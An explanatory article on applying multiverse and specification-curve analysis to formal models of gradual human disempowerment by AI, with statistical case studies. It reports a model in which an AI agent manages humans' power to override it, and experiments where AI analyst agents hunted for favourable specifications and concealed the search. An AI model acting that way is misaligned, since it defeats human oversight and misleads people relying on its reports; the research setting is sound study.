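# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of formal models of human disempowerment

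## What the method asks of a formal model

Multiverse analysis measures how much a research result depends on choices the researcher could reasonably have made differently. The researcher lists those choices, runs the analysis once for every combination, and reports all the results together. Sara Steegen and colleagues named the method in 2016. Their definition, as quoted in *IPMAN* (2026), covers running an analysis on every dataset that could result from reasonable ways of processing the raw data. Specification-curve analysis, published by Simonsohn and colleagues in 2020, sorts the results into a curve, shows which choices produced each one and, when the analysis uses data, adds a joint statistical test. *IPMAN* treats it as a form of multiverse analysis.

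Both methods were developed in statistics, but people who build theoretical models also make choices that a colleague might have made differently. These choices matter when the question is whether people will lose control of their economies, culture and governments to AI systems (human disempowerment). Some researchers have begun to answer this question with equations, and readers need to know how much the answers depend on which equations the researchers picked.

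### Numbers, equations and rules

A formal model is a set of equations or simulation rules from which conclusions follow by proof or computation. Here is a toy one. An organisation starts out with people reviewing every decision. Review takes money and time (the oversight cost), and faster rivals push the organisation to give some of it up. So each year it hands a tenth of the decisions that people still review to an AI system, with no human check of each case. That handing over is delegation. Write *h* for the share of decisions that people still review:

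- *h* next year = *h* − *a* × *h*, where *h* starts at 1 and *a* = 0.1
- People have lost control if *h* falls below 0.1 within 50 years.

The second line is the disempowerment outcome, the rule that decides whether a run of the model counts as human disempowerment. The run here counts because *h* drops below 0.1 in year 22. This result follows from the two lines, but readers could dispute the lines themselves in several ways.

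A critic might object to a parameter, which is a number in the model. If the organisation gives up a twentieth of its remaining review each year (*a* = 0.05), *h* crosses the threshold in year 45, so control is still lost, but later.

The objection might instead concern the functional form, the shape of an equation. Perhaps the pressure to delegate weakens as review becomes rare, because the last decisions under review are those where a mistake would do the most harm. One way to model this is to subtract *a* × *h*² instead of *a* × *h*. With *a* back at 0.1, people still review about 16 percent of decisions after 50 years, which reverses the conclusion. If both equations fit the available evidence about equally well, this reversal is an instance of structural sensitivity. If the modeller also chose the first equation for convenience and thought the choice didn't matter, the loss of control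 was an artefact.

Structural assumptions fix who acts, what they act on, and under which rules. The toy model contains one organisation and nobody to oppose it. If we add a regulator who each year restores review to 5 percent of the unreviewed decisions, and otherwise keep the first equation, *h* settles at one third.

Real policy models also combine parameters with structural assumptions. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Agent-Based Models as Policy Decision Tools*, compared simulations of a smallpox attack built to help governments choose between vaccinating everybody and vaccinating only the traced contacts of known cases. In a model by Kaplan and colleagues, each infectious person infects three others, a parameter taken from historical data. The model also makes the structural assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With 1,000 initial cases in a population of 10 million,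 it produced 560 deaths under mass vaccination and 110,000 when only traced contacts were vaccinated. Varying the infection rate and the size of the attack only strengthened the case for mass vaccination.

Halloran and colleagues instead simulated a community of 2,000 people who live in households and go to particular schools and playgroups. Mass vaccination still saved more lives, with 0.9 deaths per 1,000 people against 10.9 with tracing. But the gap was about twelvefold, down from nearly two hundredfold in the first model, and tracing prevented more cases per dose (2.01 against 0.5), which matters if vaccine is short. The two models also differ in the size of the attack, so the pattern of contacts may not account for the whole change, but adjusting the infection rate in the first model could not have added schools to it.

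### Why theorists have room to choose

Statisticians call the freedom to analyse data in different ways "researcher degrees of freedom", a term that *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) credits to Simmons and colleagues (2011). A medical researcher has to decide which confounding factors to adjust for, how to handle missing values and whether to merge small categories of patients, and usually neither theory nor guidance identifies a best option. Short et al. (2026) likewise observe in *Multicurious* that such choices are often defensible and rarely rest on strong theory. The freedom is not in itself misconduct, and FORRT's glossary entry *Researcher degrees of freedom* notes that the term carries no accusation, although some people use it as one. The freedom does harm when researchers try several analyses and report the one they like, because chance findings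 then look solid.

*The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a book on multiverse methods, describes a problem of unequal information, in which the analyst knows how the result changes when the assumptions change, while the reader sees only a few selected estimates.

Selective reporting can affect theory papers too, because they state the assumptions the author kept but not the ones the author tried and dropped. A modeller who expects people to lose control will probably look for a mistake if the first draft of the model leaves people in charge, but has less reason to look if it gives the expected result. After enough revisions the expected result appears, perhaps without any intent to deceive.

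In *A Framework for Questionable Research Practices in Ecological Modelling*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues use the term "model fishing" for trying variants of a model and reporting only the favourable ones. Modellers make choices that allow this at every step, from building a conceptual model in words or diagrams to turning it into equations and supplying the numbers. The paper illustrates model fishing with an invented case. A modeller wants to know which of two conservation measures would leave more animals of some species alive, but the first model can't separate the two. The modeller tries other equations without any theoretical reason and keeps the best-scoring one. It still can't separate the measures, so the modeller changes the inputs that represent them until the preferred measure wins, and publishes only that last version.

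Gould and colleagues distinguish revising a model by a rule fixed beforehand from revising it to get a particular result. They are right not to condemn every revision, because modellers have to test and repair their models. But an outsider usually can't tell from the published model which kind of revision took place.

Economists have had a version of this argument. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, criticised models that rest on dubious assumptions but whose conclusions people apply to the real economy. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes a passage from an earlier version that traces the problem to a shorthand. Someone writes that a theorist "shows that X" when the theorist showed only that X follows from certain assumptions, and X soon passes for a plausible claim about the world. Pfleiderer also uses the phrase "theoretical cherry picking" for choosing assumptions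 to get a particular result. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, replied that economists should test such models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance as unrealistic, which is a reasonable answer where there is something to test them against.

Simulations involve more modeling choices than a few equations do, because they contain more details that the modeler must specify. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that a simulation study is likely to end with an ensemble of models rather than a unique one.

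### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that people could lose control to AI without a sudden seizure of power. The argument has three steps.

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at work, at making decisions and at producing culture, so firms, governments and audiences turn to them and human participation shrinks.
2. Institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As the need fades, so does the reason to serve.
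3. The losses reinforce one another. People whose labour earns little have less to bargain with in politics, a state that depends on them less has less cause to protect their incomes, and a culture that AI systems increasingly produce may make the whole change look normal or desirable.

The end point is a society whose institutions no longer respond to human interests and whose course people can't correct, and it can come about without any AI system planning it.

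Because this argument is made in words, it can leave open questions that an equation has to settle, such as how fast an institution's concern for people falls as its need for them falls, and whether anything pushes back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only ever reinforces the risk, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, political mobilisation and people's own interpretations of events to change that course. History gives him some support, though his analogies can't show that resistance would be strong enough. In a formal model, whether to include such resistance is a structural assumption, like the regulator in the toy model, where adding one actor was enough to reverse the result.

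Competition is also a debatable assumption. Kulveit and colleagues attribute disempowerment to competition among many systems, whereas *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same outcome from a single AI agent with no rivals. The agent's goal is human welfare, but a human's power to override it detracts from that goal, so its rational strategy is to manage the override. A model without competition can therefore still produce disempowerment.

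*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a further objection. It contends that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their users don't share, or end with power in the hands of a few people. A verbal argument can leave open whether humanity has lost control when a small group of owners keeps it, but a formal model's outcome measure has to classify such a run as disempowerment or not.

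The definition of disempowerment can determine which effects a model includes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), for example, models a person who takes advice from an AI system. It measures disempowerment as what the person could have attained without the adviser minus what they can expect to attain as the relationship continues, both judged by the values they held at the start. The model omits any change the adviser makes to those values. This simplification is sensible for one person and one adviser, but Kulveit and colleagues' cultural step depends on such changes.

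### The proposal and where it stands

The proposal is to build every defensible formal version rather than look for the one right version. A modelling choice (much of the literature says "fork") is a point where the builder could defensibly have done something else, and its options are the alternatives at that point. A specification is one complete model, with one option taken at every choice. The specification set contains all the specifications admitted to an analysis. The analyst runs every one and reports the disempowerment share, which is the fraction of specifications in the set that produce the disempowerment outcome.

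The toy model has three choices so far, with two options each: *a* is 0.1 or 0.05, the pressure to delegate is proportional or weakening, and there is a regulator or there isn't. That makes eight specifications. People lose control within 50 years in two of them, or 25 percent. Both have proportional pressure and no regulator, which is more useful than the percentage for understanding the argument. If the limit is 100 years instead, people lose control in a third specification and the share rises to 37.5 percent.

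The procedure looks the same as it does for data but differs in three ways. The most basic difference is that a formal model has no dataset. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* treats raw data as given, so that a multiverse analysis can separate what the data contribute from what the assumptions contribute. In a formal model of disempowerment, the whole result comes from the assumptions. Evidence can inform individual parts of the model, such as what human review costs a firm, but no one has a record of societies that did and didn't lose control to AI, so the conclusion as a whole can't be given the test that Hatcher and Minford ask for.

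There is also no sampling error, the uncertainty that arises because a different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. The toy model gives the same result every time. Some simulations include chance events, and Halloran and colleagues ran theirs 200 times for each vaccination policy. More runs reduce that noise, but they don't reduce the doubt about whether the rules are right.

The third difference is that the set of models has no natural limit. An analyst of data also chooses a finite part of a larger space of specifications, as *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) makes explicit, but the dataset restricts which variables can enter, whereas a theorist can always invent another actor. Suppose somebody adds a third option for the toy model's structure, in which insurers restore review to 8 percent of unreviewed decisions each year. There are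 now twelve specifications, and people still lose control in two of them, so the share has fallen from 25 to 17 percent although nobody has learned anything about the world. Reading the share as a probability would therefore need a separate justification. Even in data analysis, a large number of specifications does not make the result reliable. *IPMAN* reports that Auspurg (2025) criticised an analysis of 3.6 billion specifications for overstating uncertainty, because many of them were poorly justified.

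Nobody appears to have carried out the proposal. Five searches on 6 December 2026, three of the arXiv preprint archive and two of the wider web, found no published study that reports the share of specifications that end in human disempowerment, though they could have missed a paper that uses different terms. The closest work they found is *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to three published studies in computational social science. One of the three uses generative models of networks, and the analysis of another covers 960 combinations of choices.

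A multiverse analysis need not take much computing power. The software behind *The Many Worlds of Analysis* estimates 1,000 statistical specifications in seconds on an ordinary computer, and small theoretical models can run just as fast. For data analyses, writing the variants need not take much labour either. Jessica (2026), a contributor to a statistics blog, considers it already basically true in *What a multiverse good for anyway?* that an AI agent can construct a multiverse from an empirical paper. She asks how much more anyone would learn from the average paper if this became routine.

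## How the method works on data

What we can learn from a multiverse depends on which specifications the analyst includes, and statisticians were arguing about that choice long before the method had a name. The argument began with regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors, called control variables, constant. Using different control variables can change the estimate.

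In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, in which the researcher runs the regression with every possible combination of controls. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, report that he counted a relationship as robust only if it was statistically significant in all of them. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. This standard is harsh because a real effect can fail it through a single badly chosen combination. Sala-i-Martin relaxed it in 1997 by averaging the test results instead.

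Leamer varied only the control variables. Steegen and colleagues varied earlier decisions about whom to exclude and how to code the answers. Their examples contained 120 to 210 specifications, and they expected most multiverses to be smaller. Simonsohn and colleagues then considered every choice that turns a hypothesis into a calculation, including how to measure each variable and which kind of regression to run.

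### Building and testing a specification curve

Their main example is a 2014 study in which Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal later published four critical letters. One said that the regression needed an extra term involving damage, and another said that damage didn't belong in it at all. Each letter gave readers a specification in which the effect vanished, but no way to tell whether that specification was typical.

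The first step of a specification-curve analysis is to decide which specifications to admit. Each has to pass three tests:

1. The specification has to fit the theory. Jung and colleagues tested whether feminine names cost more lives as storms do more damage, since ignoring a harmless storm kills nobody. Their hypothesis also implies a plain difference in deaths between feminine and masculine names, so Simonsohn and colleagues admitted both versions.
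2. It has to be statistically valid. Jung and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as deaths. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths is also defensible, and an earlier paper on disaster deaths had used one.
3. It must not duplicate another specification. Log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) give practically the same result, so only one of them should go in.

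The first two tests need expert judgement, and experts will disagree. Convention also influences the choices. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) thought it sensible to add tropical storms, which would have more than doubled the sample, but left them out because few papers can extend their data so easily.

They varied which extreme storms they dropped, how they measured the femininity of a name, which regression they ran, what form the predicted effect took, and what they controlled for. The reported total is 1,728 specifications.

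The second step is a plot with two panels. The upper panel shows each estimate as a dot, sorted from lowest to highest, and marks in the lower panel show which options produced it. If all the marks for one option are at one end, that option strongly affects the result. For the hurricanes, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more when the name was feminine. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 were significant. Negative estimates came only from unusual combinations of options, such as an ordinary regression with the logarithm of damage and no control for the year.

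The original finding by Jung and colleagues depended on a combination of choices. Even with their storms and their treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. Readers can therefore judge the finding fragile without deciding which of the four letters was right.

The third step is the joint test of the whole curve. Of the 1,728 specifications, 37 gave significant results, or about 2 percent. Comparing that share with the 5 percent expected by chance doesn't work, because the specifications all use the same storms and their results tend to be correlated.

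Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the names among the storms. This left the deaths, damage and dates unchanged but removed any real connection between names and deaths, so the null hypothesis of no effect was true by construction. They made 500 shuffled datasets and ran all 1,728 specifications on each. In 425 of them, at least 37 specifications were significant, the number found in the real data. The real names therefore produced no more significant results than random names usually do (*p* = 425/500 = 0.85).

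Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is doubtful here because all the storms before 1979 had female names and storms were deadlier in earlier decades. But this flaw would tend to make feminine names look more dangerous, so it can't be used to defend the finding.

The same test gave a very different answer for a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names and other names. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications for each of its two conclusions and summarised every curve by three numbers, each with its own *p*-value:

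| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Significant estimates with that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricanes kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (*p* = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (*p* = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (*p* = 0.850) |
| Black names get fewer calls from employers | 3.1 points fewer (*p* < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (*p* = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (*p* < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (*p* = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (*p* = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (*p* = 0.162) |

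All 90 specifications showed Black names getting fewer calls, but that agreement isn't significant on its own (middle column). About a quarter of the shuffled datasets also produced 90 estimates with the same sign, and counting these ties as half gives the *p*-value of 0.125. Specifications that share most of their components tend to agree whether or not there is a real effect. Versions of a formal model share most of their equations, so their agreement calls for the same caution.

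When the factor was not randomly assigned, analysts use a bootstrap. They subtract the estimated effect from the outcome so that no effect remains, then build new datasets by drawing rows at random with replacement.

With both procedures, the joint test still works when some of the regressions are flawed, because the flaws affect the real curve and the comparison curves alike. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no effect and analysed them with a regression that was wrong for the data, using five different stand-ins for the same hidden variable. Each regression produced a false positive more than 40 percent of the time, but the joint test did so only about 5 percent of the time, which is the intended rate. This protection isn't available for a formal model, because it has no data to shuffle.

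### Specifications that fail to run

Hurricane regressions are so simple that nearly all of them produce an answer. Simulations and other heavy computations often fail to produce one, and researchers seldom report these failures. The three re-analyses in *Making Uncertainty Visible* show that a multiverse can reveal a lot about them.

Chan and Rauchfleisch (2023) asked whether news outlets write more about China when their country trades more with it. They searched about 1.5 million articles from 61 outlets in 11 countries for Chinese keywords. They estimated that the logarithm of coverage rises by 0.25 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.34) for each unit increase in the logarithm of imports, so a country with 2.7 times the imports has about 28 percent more coverage.

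The re-analysis varied six choices:

| Choice | Original option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | chinese, china, beijing, shanghai | chinese, china |
| Keyword matches an article needs | 1 | 10 |
| Articles an outlet needs | 1,000 | 0 |
| Measure of trade | log imports | log exports, or the average of the two logs |
| Statistical model | negative binomial | Poisson |
| Prior (what the model assumes about the effect before seeing the data) | normal, spread 1 | normal, spread 0.5 or 2 |

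That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 144 specifications. Every one that ran gave a positive estimate, and about 66 percent of the estimates were larger than the original 0.25. Most of the intervals also excluded zero, and nearly all the exceptions combined exports with the stricter rule of ten keyword matches. The finding is robust to these choices, although nobody tried physical or cultural distance in place of trade.

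Some specifications did not finish because the algorithm got stuck. All of them used the negative binomial model, needed only one keyword match and excluded outlets with fewer than 1,000 articles. The original study used these same options, so the failures clustered around the published analysis. When the re-analysts ran every specification ten times, each succeeded at least five times, and all the failures again involved the negative binomial model. A researcher can rerun the program after such a failure without readers learning of it.

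Model failures were a bigger problem in the second case. Beffel and Neal (2023) studied friendships among 677 pupils in 34 classrooms by fitting a statistical network model to each classroom and pooling the results. Only 12 of the 34 models fitted acceptably. They concluded from those 12 that helpful children have more friends and that children befriend others about as helpful as themselves.

The re-analysis refitted every classroom under each of 324 specifications, for a total of 11,016 network models. The choices it varied included technical ones few readers would think about, such as the algorithm's stopping rule and the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws). The first conclusion held up, with only 5 of the 324 intervals including zero, but the second held in only 47 specifications.

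That second conclusion depended most on how the analysts measured the difference between two children's helpfulness scores. With the absolute difference, as in the original, 41 of 162 intervals excluded zero, but with the squared difference only 6 did. The number of usable classrooms also varied, from 3 to 12, and fewer classrooms mean wider intervals. Part of the apparent fragility therefore comes from lost data, and counting significant results can't distinguish that from a real conflict between specifications.

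The third study, by Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), used machine learning to label sentences by German-speaking politicians and found that left-leaning parties use more language of warmth and community. The re-analysis had 960 specifications, which used various language models and older classifiers to label the sentences. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but most had uncertainty intervals that included zero when the sample was reduced to 300 sentences from each party.

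One language model, Teuken, left more than half of the sentences unlabelled in every specification that used it. The missing labels were spread unevenly across the parties, which can bias comparisons between them. Another model failed completely in 36 cases. The re-analysis also left out DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the published result, because researchers can't reliably reproduce the output of a model they don't host themselves. The multiverse therefore contains only alternatives to the original specification.

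A theorist meets the same problem when a set of equations has no solution or a simulation never settles down. If the failed runs are mostly those with strong competition, for example, dropping them changes the disempowerment share. The number of failed runs and the modeling options that led to them belong in the results.

### The dispute over 3.6 billion estimates

By 2025, multiverses had grown much larger than Steegen and colleagues expected. *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) examines what explains democratisation, trust in institutions, regional public services and the generosity of welfare states. The welfare-state analysis, by far the largest, covered 33 countries and 18 explanatory variables, which can form 262,143 sets. Ganslmeier and Vlandas combined each set with seven groups of countries, three periods, six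 measures of generosity, four ways of adjusting for fixed differences between countries and years, and three ways of calculating the margin of error.

The product is 396,360,216 regressions. Each regression yields an estimate for every explanatory variable in it. The famous figure of 3.6 billion is the number of these estimates across the four topics, and the number of distinct specifications is much smaller.

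For most of the welfare-state variables, between 20 and 40 percent of the estimates were significant at the looser 10 percent level. Nearly all the variables had many significant estimates in both directions, so a researcher could have published either a positive or a negative effect. Results for trust in institutions were more consistent. For example, education and satisfaction with the government predicted trust in the expected direction fairly consistently.

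Ganslmeier and Vlandas tested which choices mattered by picking a regression at random, changing one choice and checking whether the estimate switched between positive, negative and non-significant. They repeated this 50,000 times, then checked the pattern with a logistic regression and a neural network. In all three analyses, the choice of countries, the period and the measure of the outcome mattered more than the controls, so Leamer's original method would have missed most of this variation.

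The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that most of these specifications were poorly justified, and she backed her objection with explicit rules. Her rules, as Okubo (2026) describes them in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, exclude inferior estimation methods and samples or outcome measures that aren't equivalent. They also exclude regressions that omit a common cause of the factor and the outcome, or that control for something the factor affects. When she respecified one of the four applications, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications (1.25 percent) passed.

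To screen out bad regressions, Ganslmeier and Vlandas dropped those whose explanatory variables overlapped too strongly and, separately, kept only the 10 percent that fitted best. The results barely changed either way. But a regression can fit well and still be wrong for the research question. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from her group in Munich, describes selecting models by fit as a practice that can mislead.

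In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas argued that scholars disagree about which models are justified, and that leaving out a variable can bias a result just as including a bad one can. An analyst who narrows the set of models first may assume away the uncertainty the exercise is meant to measure.

Auspurg has the stronger argument about the headline numbers. A variable might raise welfare spending in Scandinavia and lower it in southern Europe. The change of sign would then reflect a real difference between the countries, and it would be a mistake to count it as uncertainty about a single effect. The choice of countries was among the choices that changed the results most. Auspurg's rules also match the original method of Simonsohn and colleagues, which excludes specifications that the researcher considers invalid.

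The reply is still right that somebody has to apply the rules, and that person can tilt the outcome. Padding can also work in the opposite direction, by producing agreement that means nothing. *Making Uncertainty Visible* imagines an analyst with a billion observations who computes the average a million times, leaving out a different observation near the middle each time. The million results would agree almost perfectly.

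### Running a multiverse within causal graphs

Okubo, a sociologist at Toyo University, proposed a way to resolve this dispute in September 2026. He observes that most of Auspurg's rules can be written down and checked, but one depends on a causal claim. A confounder affects both the factor under study and the outcome, so the analyst has to control for it. A mediator carries part of the factor's effect on the outcome, so controlling for it removes that part. The analyst can't tell from the data alone which of the two a variable is.

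His solution is to have people draw their claims. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The analyst states which effect is in question and lists the variables whose role people dispute.
2. For each coherent combination of roles, the analyst draws a graph and gives a source or an explicit reason for every disputed role. The set should include the defensible graph that is least favourable to the analyst's own conclusion.
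3. A mathematical rule then determines which sets of controls isolate the effect if a given graph is correct.
4. The analyst runs only those specifications and reports the results separately for each graph.

Others had suggested separate multiverses for rival causal structures before, and had built small ones by hand. Okubo automated the enumeration and added a way to divide up the disagreement. Let *μ* be the average estimate under a graph and *v* the variance of the estimates around that average. With equal weight on every graph:

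- *W* = the average of *v* over the graphs (disagreement within graphs)
- *B* = the variance of *μ* across the graphs (disagreement between graphs)
- structural share = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Suppose one graph allows two specifications with estimates of −1 and 1, and a second allows two with estimates of 0 and 2. The averages are 0 and 1, so *B* is 0.25. Each *v* is 1, so *W* is 1 and the structural share is 20 percent. If an extra option doubles the number of specifications in each graph, and each new specification returns its graph's average, *W* falls to 0.5 and the share rises to 33 percent, although the graphs' averages have not changed. The structural share therefore depends on which specifications the analyst lists, just as adding the insurers lowered the disempowerment share in the toy model. For this reason, Okubo wants analysts to report the differences between graphs in real units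 alongside the share.

Reporting results separately for each structure is the part of the method that carries over most easily to formal models. For the toy model, this would mean reporting one disempowerment share for the specifications with a regulator and another for those without.

Pooling estimates from different graphs can hide large disagreements about the size of an effect. Okubo simulated data with a true effect of 0.5 and analysed them under four rival graphs. The average estimate was 0.50 under the true graph and 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09 under the others. Yet all the pooled estimates were positive and 98.7 percent were significant, so most readers would call the result robust.

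He then tried the method on real data, starting with two cases for which Muñoz and Young (2018) had already run large multiverses. One was the hurricane case. The four graphs differed on whether the year affects both names and deaths, and on whether damage depends partly on the name, because people who aren't afraid of a storm prepare less. Only 2.8 percent of 144 specifications were significant. The effect was weak under all four graphs, so bad controls can't be why the finding looked fragile.

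This re-analysis also showed that a graph cannot determine what form the equation should take. Two of the graphs permit damage as a control, but in the full sample, the negative binomial regressions that included damage in plain dollars predicted between 3.9 and 41 times as many deaths as occurred.

The second case is an American job-training programme. An experiment found that the training raised yearly earnings by about $1,794, which provides a benchmark for other estimates. Analysts who compare the trainees with ordinary survey respondents have to control for differences between the two groups. Across 256 sets of controls, the estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700, and barely half were positive.

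Okubo found no account of who enters such programmes that would justify ignoring entrants' earlier earnings. The two graphs he was prepared to defend both require controlling for those earnings, and the average estimates under them were $967 and $1,003. A second method, designed like the experiment to measure the effect on the trainees themselves, gave $1,331 and $1,405. Estimates from the specifications that omitted earlier earnings and were valid only under a graph he didn't defend all fell below the benchmark's margin of error, so in this case an outside test supported the decision to exclude those specifications.

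The third case estimates how much more workers earn when a union contract sets their pay. In a sample of 595 American household heads, 78 percent of 768 estimates had the same sign, and the pooled result failed a standard test of robustness. Only 16 of these estimates were valid under any of six graphs, and all 16 were positive and significant. Many of the others left out a basic variable such as schooling. The remaining disagreement was about occupation. The premium is about 11 percent if people's occupation determines whether they get a union job, and about 7 percent if union jobs lead people into different occupations.

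By contrast, all 768 estimates from a second sample, of 534 workers, were positive and significant. This made the pooled result look very robust, but about 96 percent of the estimates were not valid under any of the six graphs. The pooled average was also higher than the average under any one graph.

The union result is less secure than the job-training one. Okubo acknowledges that he drew the disputed arrows from his own hypotheses. He also considered a seventh graph, in which a worker's earlier occupation affects who gets a union job, and the union job affects the later occupation. Under that graph, no set of controls in these data can isolate the premium.

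The method therefore makes the analyst's judgement visible, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. In another simulation, Okubo left the true graph out of the set. Each remaining graph produced tightly clustered, significant and wrong estimates, and nothing within any graph's results indicated the error. When he added a hidden common cause missing from every graph, even the otherwise correct graph overstated the effect by 0.20, and the diagnostics looked the same as before.

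## What independent analysts and AI agents choose

A specification set written by one person contains only the options that person thought of, just as Okubo's results covered only the graphs he drew. One way around this limit is to give the same question to other analysts and record which options they choose. Researchers have done this with hundreds of people and with thousands of runs by AI agents (here, programs built on language models that write and run their own analysis code).

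### Human teams

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine didn't. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams six hypotheses about a futures market. Gao and Xiao (2026) recount in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* that the middle half of those teams' estimates covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty.

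The organisers of such experiments may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They left out papers whose data they couldn't get or whose original result had failed a reproduction check. They took one claim from each paper and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the paper and its data. The analysts used their own judgement and reported one main result each. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses.

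About 74 percent of the re-analyses reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. If each re-analysis had the same 74 percent chance of doing so, five analysts would all reach it for only about 22 claims, so the disagreement seems to be concentrated in some claims. The number of unanimous claims would fall if each claim had more analysts.

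Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Of the re-analyses, 34 percent came within 0.05 of the original value and 57 percent within 0.20. The new effects tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher departed from the original results about as often as the rest. Larger samples didn't bring more agreement either. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, perhaps because an experiment leaves the analyst fewer choices.

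Five analysts can't cover all the defensible options for a dataset. They had also read the original paper, which may have made their choices more like the paper's, although some may have wanted to find something new. The experiment therefore measures how much a few informed people differ, and the full range of defensible options is probably wider.

### How instructions and beliefs steer AI agents

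With AI agents, an experimenter can change the analyst's beliefs and keep everything else the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three questions: the red-card question, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. They fixed the quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely by answering different questions.

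The study used four language models and five personas (descriptions in the prompt of how the agent should approach the task). One persona was neutral, one treated the hypothesis as implausible, and one treated it as plausible. The other two instructed the agent to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these also instructed it not to mention the search in its report.

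The most extreme persona supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical persona did, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The two personas that merely held a belief differed only modestly. The choice of language model also shifted the conclusions, especially on the red-card and programming questions.

A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run, including the code, and passed 67 percent. It rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most extreme persona and 21 percent of those with a sceptical one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it, so the personas also influenced some analyses that the auditor considered valid.

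Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief alone had larger effects. They started from an experiment in which 42 human teams estimated how immigration affects support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raises support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The two groups' estimates differed on average by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population.

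Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72 percent of the corresponding gap between human analysts. A gap of 0.008 remained when the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

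Despite the 72 percent figure, the agents didn't behave like people in every respect. When the experimenters compared the strength of the statistical evidence instead of the size of the effect, the gap between the agents was nearly nine times the human gap.

The logs show that the gap arose after the first round, in which the two groups got nearly the same results. Two agents with opposite beliefs later saw almost identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took the estimates as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to control for them, which is a legitimate choice. The groups also came to prefer different measures. Counting all the immigrants who live in a country usually gave negative results, while counting new arrivals tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used new arrivals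 more often. When choosing a final specification, agents again favoured results that suited their belief.

Reviewers had trouble catching this because they saw only a summary of the reported specification, not the 99 others. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. Human experts checked 40 reports, and a majority of the experts passed 31. But the experts often disagreed, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an analysis was sound.

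It isn't clear why belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that these agents had to try 100 specifications before choosing, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result.

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the *m*-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run on the same data:

- *m* = 2 × the smaller of two shares: the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and the share at or above it.

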